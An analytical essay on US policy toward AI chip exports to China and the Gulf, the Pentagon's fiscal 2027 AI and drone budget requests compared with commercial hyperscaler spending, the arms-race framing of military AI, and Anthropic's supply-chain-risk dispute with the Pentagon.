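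The evidence mostly favors Amodei. Huawei is already short of the memory its chips need, so losing some customers would do little to slow it for now. Beijing also subsidizes its chip makers and controls imports, so it can admit enough American chips to help its laboratories and keep out any that would hurt Huawei. The United States would therefore find it very hard to make China dependent on American chips against Beijing's will. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they bought Chinese chips too.

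China's dependence on American chips gives the United States power only if it might cut off the supply, but the more likely a cutoff seems, the more reason China has to make its own chips. The sudden ban on the H20 in April 2025 can only have strengthened that reason.

The argument that Nvidia needs sales to China to fund its research is weaker than it used to be. H20 sales made up about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025, even though the ban stopped them before the quarter ended. By mid-2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $96.2 billion, about 40 times what it earned from licensed sales to China that autumn (Nvidia, 2026). Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the November rule would not reduce total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. If so, Nvidia can pay for its research without China.

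### Exports that add to a rival's strength

Arms exports such as the Rafale usually help the seller's own side, but exports to a rival also increase the threat to the seller. In the worked example of Richardson's equations, an extra push of 6 in one state raised its arms by 8 units and its rival's by 4. If state A's exports gave its rival B that push, A would buy 4 more units in response to a build-up its own exporters supplied, and might buy them from the same companies.

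Nvidia sells AI chips to both American and Chinese companies, so its sales to one side could lead the other to buy more. If H200s improved Chinese models, American laboratories would have a reason to buy more of Nvidia's newest chips. There is no sign yet that this has happened. American companies were already increasing their spending very quickly to compete with each other, and the licensed sales to China were too small to change the balance much.

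### The Gulf agreements and the American AI Exports Program

The dependence argument is more convincing for countries that can't make their own chips. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-center equipment, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aims were to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

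The largest agreements were with Gulf states. When Trump visited in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, planned to buy several hundred thousand over five years. American companies would get large orders, and the UAE promised to invest in data centers in the United States. Officials also cited security, saying that the Gulf states might otherwise build with Chinese technology.

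The first large approval for companies in the two countries was much smaller than the promises. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed exports of tens of thousands of chips, worth an estimated $1 billion. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected because of both countries' human rights records and close ties to China. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses the concern about China, since it covers data centers worldwide, including in the Gulf, but it doesn't address human rights.

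### What explains the decisions on China?

The dependence argument can't by itself explain why policy changed. Huang was already making it before the administration banned the H20 in April 2025, and his argument was much the same when the administration allowed the chip again in August. The supercomputer risk also remained.

Huawei's progress may have been part of what changed by December. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, cited reports that this progress influenced the decision. Moolenaar argued that the progress relied on components Huawei had obtained illegally from Taiwan and South Korea, and that its next chip would be worse.

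The timing fits lobbying better. Huang met Trump and Republican senators on December 3, 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Trump announced the H200 sales five days later. Warren says Huang also lobbied successfully to remove chip restrictions from that year's defense bill. One of them would have made chip companies serve American buyers first.

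Nvidia also reportedly gave $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna said that Nvidia gave it while the administration was reviewing chip exports, but Huang denied a connection. Huang's messages with the president might help show whether there was one, but he told the committees that he had been deleting them regularly.

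A meeting five days before a decision is still weak evidence that the meeting caused it, because Huang had been lobbying for months and the decision also followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Trump presented the sales as an agreement with Xi, so the chips may have been part of a wider trade deal. Former officials criticized the administration for negotiating over national security to get trade concessions or revenue.

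The government's reasons were inconsistent. The January rule lists national security as its main direct benefit, but Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The manufacturing argument is doubtful because the H200 is made in Taiwan. The 25 percent fee does benefit taxpayers, but it fits poorly with a plan to create dependence, since it either raises the price in China, which helps Huawei, or reduces the revenue Nvidia can spend on research.

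Commercial interest doesn't explain everything either. Nvidia also asked to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The administration also approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to ship. These limits probably reflect concern about security, though they also fit the dependence argument for selling chips that are good enough to attract customers but too old to give away the American lead.

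The rule on remote access is the clearest case of security prevailing over sales. It came four days after Huang resigned over reports of affairs, one of them with a Chinese executive who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang denies that the relationship compromised national security, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he left, following pressure from Trump. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but the rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have started writing it before he resigned.

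Commercial interest and trade bargaining therefore explain the timing of the administration's approvals better than the dependence argument does, while security concerns explain which chips it held back. On December 1, 2026, Huang told House members that Nvidia should be allowed to sell the withheld Blackwell chips to China too, according to the committee chairman's account in Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*.

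## Pentagon spending on AI compared with commercial investment

The Trump administration gave national security as the main benefit of its rule on chip sales to China, and officials often give the same reason for building AI at home. Yet the Pentagon provides very little of the money for this build-up, though it would provide much of it if military demand were behind the spending. Even the administration's record budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, includes far less for AI computing than four companies are spending.

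### Comparing like with like

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, 2025 | $412 billion | Spent |
| The same four companies, 2026 | about $730 billion | Planned |
| Pentagon computing infrastructure for AI, fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | Requested, for use over several years |
| Other Pentagon AI and joint command systems, fiscal 2027 | $12.5 billion | Requested |
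| Pentagon drones and other autonomous systems, fiscal 2027 | $54 billion | Requested |
| Venture-backed defense startups in the US and Europe, January to October 2025 | $7.7 billion | Raised from investors |

The Pentagon figures come from *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The startup figure comes from Bego's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), a paper for Chatham House, a research institute in London. Bego also puts all private defense investment in 2025 at more than $48 billion. Both investment figures are rough because Bego's source dates from August 2025, before the period they cover had ended.

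Only the first three rows are comparable, because they all measure money for data centers and the machines inside them. The Pentagon's $46 billion is 6 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, or about 23 days of their spending. The Pentagon would spread the money over several years, so its share in any one year would be even smaller. The closest match to a hyperscaler's spending is probably the "AI Arsenal", a plan for secure government-owned data centers filled with new supercomputers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives its cost as $29.5 billion, which appears to be part of the $46 billion.

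The other rows are harder to compare because much of the money for autonomous systems would go to airframes, boats and spare parts, while startups spend investors' money on salaries and offices as well as equipment.

### The $54.6 billion request for drones

The largest increase in the 2027 request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It replaced Replicator, a Biden administration program to buy thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million in 2026, and the request would give it $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much.

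Only $1 billion of this was in the ordinary budget. The Pentagon hoped to get the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, divides that money as follows.

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Drones and other uncrewed systems | $16.85 billion |
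| Defenses against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of container platforms | $13.53 billion |
| Software and controls that let the systems work together | $4.5 billion |
| Personnel, exercises and maintenance | $4.32 billion |

Drones and logistics account for 57 percent of the money. Software, the category most clearly about AI, accounts for 8 percent, so news reports that treat the whole sum as AI spending greatly overstate how much goes to AI.

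The 242-fold increase is also misleading because other parts of the Pentagon were already buying drones. The Pentagon asked for $16.5 billion for autonomous systems and defenses against drones in 2026 and about $75 billion in 2027, according to figures in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. That is still a very large increase for one year, to about four and a half times the 2026 request.

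The Pentagon has a real security reason to buy more drones. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, pointed to Ukraine, where both sides use cheap drones on a large scale and change their designs within weeks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators that the rules on autonomous weapons needed updating because of what adversaries could do and what the United States had learned in its war with Iran (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

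These are reasons to spend more, but they don't explain why the right amount is $54.6 billion. NDTV Profit's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Plan Draws Rare Republican Pushback* reports that the Pentagon gave "scant justification" for the increase. Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, doubted that the administration had a complete plan for the extra money across the whole budget. The classified details may contain a better case, but the public evidence doesn't show whether a smaller program would have met the need.

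### What Congress had approved by December 2026

By early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year, Congress had not approved any of the $54.6 billion.

| Source | Amount for the drone group |
|---|---|
| Administration's request | $54.6 billion |
| House and Senate Armed Services Committees | $1 billion each |
| House Appropriations Committee | $1 billion |
| Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, November | $3 billion or $4 billion |
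| Enacted for 2027 | Nothing |

The Congressional Research Service recorded the first three committees' figures. The Senate figure is uncertain. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reports $3 billion in total, while MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes an "additional" $3 billion, which may be on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request.

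A stopgap law is keeping the government open until December 11. It funds military construction largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If it funds the drone group the same way, the group has about $45 million for the ten weeks the law covers.

The reconciliation bill would have to supply nearly all the rest. In the summer the House voted 216 to 214 for a framework for the bill, with only $60 billion for the military instead of the $350 billion requested (Financial Express' *The Pentagon’s $1.5 trn bill*). If drones kept their share of the smaller package, they would get about $9 billion. Democrats won both chambers in November, and some are considering a total defense budget nearer $1 trillion than the $1.45 trillion requested (IBTimes UK's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defence Budget Faces Democratic Blockade* (2026)).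 On December 2 Trump insisted that the request "cannot be cut", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* describes reconciliation as apparently at a dead end.

Many lawmakers objected more to the use of reconciliation than to the drones. House appropriators called the reliance on it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders, which a one-time payment can't guarantee. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

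Still, the senators' choices suggest that drones were not their first priority. The administration had also requested $43.4 billion for multiyear missile and munitions contracts through reconciliation. The Senate bill moves $40.6 billion for such contracts into the ordinary budget, over 90 percent of the request, but only about 6 percent of the drone money. It also adds more for extra F-35 fighters ($4.1 billion) than for the drone group. The Iran war had used up a lot of munitions, which is a good security reason for the difference. But missiles and fighters also come from established factories with workers and suppliers in many states, an advantage most drone companies don't yet have.

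### Is military AI an arms race?

CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre, argues that countries are competing over military AI but that the competition does not fit the usual definition of an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon like a tank or a missile, and most of its uses are civilian.

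Such technologies can still change the balance of power, mainly by making some economies richer. Britain and Germany industrialized early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by only 7 percent. Countries may therefore be in a race to adopt AI throughout their economies even if they are not in an arms race.

Scharre also objected that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. An arms race involves unusually high or fast-growing military spending, and he estimated that AI made up only about 1 percent of the US defense budget. He still thought the competition was dangerous, because a military that feared falling behind might deploy AI systems before testing them properly.

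If Congress approved the Pentagon's full 2027 request, AI and joint command systems would take 4 percent of a $1.45 trillion budget. Adding autonomous systems would raise the share to nearly 8 percent. But $46 billion of the AI and command money is for computing and depends on a reconciliation bill. Without that bill, AI and command systems would get at most $12.5 billion, or 1.1 percent of the ordinary budget of $1.1 trillion. Scharre's estimate of 1 percent therefore still roughly describes what the Pentagon is likely to get.

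His point that AI is not a weapon applies less well to the drone group, since attack drones clearly are weapons. If the group's budget did grow to tens of billions of dollars and China bought more drones in response, the two countries could be in a drone arms race. The officials' reasons only partly fit that description. Michael is concerned about a rival, China, whereas Whitney's concern, drawn from Ukraine, is a change in how wars are fought. An army learning from another country's war may buy the same weapons as one reacting to a rival, but it would have no reason to stop buying them because the rival did.

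### The military as first customer for integrated circuits

The Pentagon was once a far more important customer for integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on a single chip, than it is for AI. One of their first large uses was in the guidance computer of a later Minuteman missile. The economist John Tilton published the standard figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The last column multiplies the total by the military share.

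| Year | US production | Average price per circuit | Military share | Military purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | $4 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $35 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $78 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $115 million |

The military share of circuit purchases fell by almost two-thirds in six years. Military purchases grew almost thirtyfold, but civilian purchases grew faster, from nothing to almost $200 million. In 1962, few civilian companies would pay $50 for a circuit, but missile designers would because they badly needed to save weight. Filling their orders gave manufacturers the practice that made circuits cheap enough for other buyers.

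The Pentagon also paid for much early AI research, but private investors and technology companies financed today's large models. The military began buying them after hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots. Even if Congress approved the whole $46 billion and the Pentagon spent it in a single year, that would be only 6 percent of the combined spending of the military and the four companies. With AI models, the military benefits from what companies learn while serving civilian customers, a reversal of the 1960s, when civilian buyers benefited from what manufacturers had learned on military orders.

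Small attack drones may be an exception. Few civilians need a drone that can navigate when an enemy jams its signals, so the military could again be the first large buyer. Bego expects some of this technology to spread to civilian uses, possibly including monitoring remote oil and gas sites.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each agreed to supply AI to the US military. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

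The designation led to conflicting court rulings, which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

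Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. The full $200 million equaled about a seventh of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and a year later the company took in that much in about 26 hours. Its revenue grew by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, during the dispute, though it might have grown faster if military contractors hadn't had a reason to avoid Claude. A traditional arms maker such as General Dynamics would have much less room to refuse, because it can't sell its tanks to the public if the Army dislikes its terms.

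The Pentagon could also manage without Anthropic, though perhaps not immediately. Maven, a system that helps the military choose targets, was reportedly running Claude when the war with Iran began on February 28, about a week before the designation took effect. But the Pentagon's internal AI service, GenAI.mil, also offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The military has no comparable model of its own, so it needs at least one of these companies to accept the government's terms, but it doesn't depend on any single one.

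The government's spending mattered little to Anthropic, so its power over the company came from the law. The same was true of Nvidia in 2025, when the export license requirement for its H20 chip led to a $4.5 billion charge, more than 20 times the value of Anthropic's contract. A company that doesn't need the Pentagon as a customer may still want to stay on good terms with it, because the government can restrict exports, label a supplier a risk or open investigations.

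### Investors who need military contracts

Bego finds that commercial AI companies and defense ministries are forming closer ties, especially in the United States. Large technology companies signed Pentagon contracts worth an estimated $53 billion between 2018 and 2022, and AI laboratories have since followed. Bego warns that the two sides may come to depend on each other and form a powerful "tech-military complex". This could also make other countries more suspicious of American technology.

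The largest companies still depend only weakly on military spending. $53 billion over five years is less than $11 billion a year. The dependence is much stronger for companies that sell mainly to the military, such as Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany, and for their investors. These companies have few civilian customers, so they have the same reason to lobby as a missile maker.

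*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) asks Congress to add a specific budget line for AI software, because the Iran war has drained the accounts that military commands use to buy it. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to those commands, and acknowledges the company's interest. The article also points out that investors expect returns, and that most companies selling this software rely on government contracts to provide them. The argument may well be right, since a command that is short of money for fuel and training will probably postpone new software, but a supplier would make the same argument even if the software were unnecessary.

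Defense-technology companies are becoming an interest group, but they aren't yet a powerful one. According to Lackey, they receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. Congress gave tank suppliers work that the Army hadn't asked for, but no committee has offered even a tenth of the $54.6 billion that the administration requested for drones. Drone makers may have helped persuade the administration, but there is no sign yet that they can persuade Congress.

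Approving the $54.6 billion would strengthen the pressure to keep spending. By Peltier's estimate of average jobs per dollar of defense spending, it would support about 260,000 jobs, compared with fewer than 5,000 for the $1 billion in the ordinary request. Jules Hurst, then in charge of the Pentagon's budget, said the Pentagon used reconciliation partly for one-time increases, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. But companies that had built factories and hired workers to fill the orders would want the spending to continue, as Dassault's suppliers may when their current orders run out.

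### If military or commercial demand disappeared

If the Pentagon and other militaries stopped buying AI, the race to build data centers and more capable models would continue at nearly the same speed. The large AI laboratories would lose some contracts, and many defense startups would probably fail. But the four largest hyperscalers would be barely affected, since most of their customers are businesses and consumers, and they already had too little computing power to meet demand. Alphabet would still fear losing its search business to a rival's assistant.

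Commercial demand would be much harder to replace. Matching the four companies' planned spending for 2026 would take half of the Pentagon's 2027 request, or 72 percent of the $1.01 trillion it received for 2026. The $46 billion for computing infrastructure equals about six weeks of Nvidia's sales at the mid-2026 rate. The military could keep using the models it already had, and a government that feared China might pay for a smaller program to improve them. Drones would be affected less than large models, because recognizing a target takes far less computing power than training a chatbot. But drones' chips, cameras and batteries are cheap largely because civilians buy similar parts in enormous numbers, so drones would become more expensive too.

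These comparisons cover only military purchases, but concern about China also helps the industry in other ways. Companies cite it when asking for lighter regulation, and the government cites it when helping them sell abroad. If that concern disappeared along with the military's orders, companies might face stricter rules and have more trouble getting permits and electricity. That could slow them more than losing the contracts would, though they would still have reasons to compete with one another.

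A partial fall in commercial demand is more likely than a complete one. Bego suggests that governments might then support the market for strategic reasons, which would prolong the high spending. France did something similar when it took delivery of its own Rafale jets early. There is no evidence that the Pentagon designed its $46 billion request as a rescue, and cloud companies had more customers than they could serve when the Pentagon made the request. But if those customers disappeared, government-owned data centers would be an easy way to buy chips that nobody else wanted, and officials could truthfully say that the military had a use for them.
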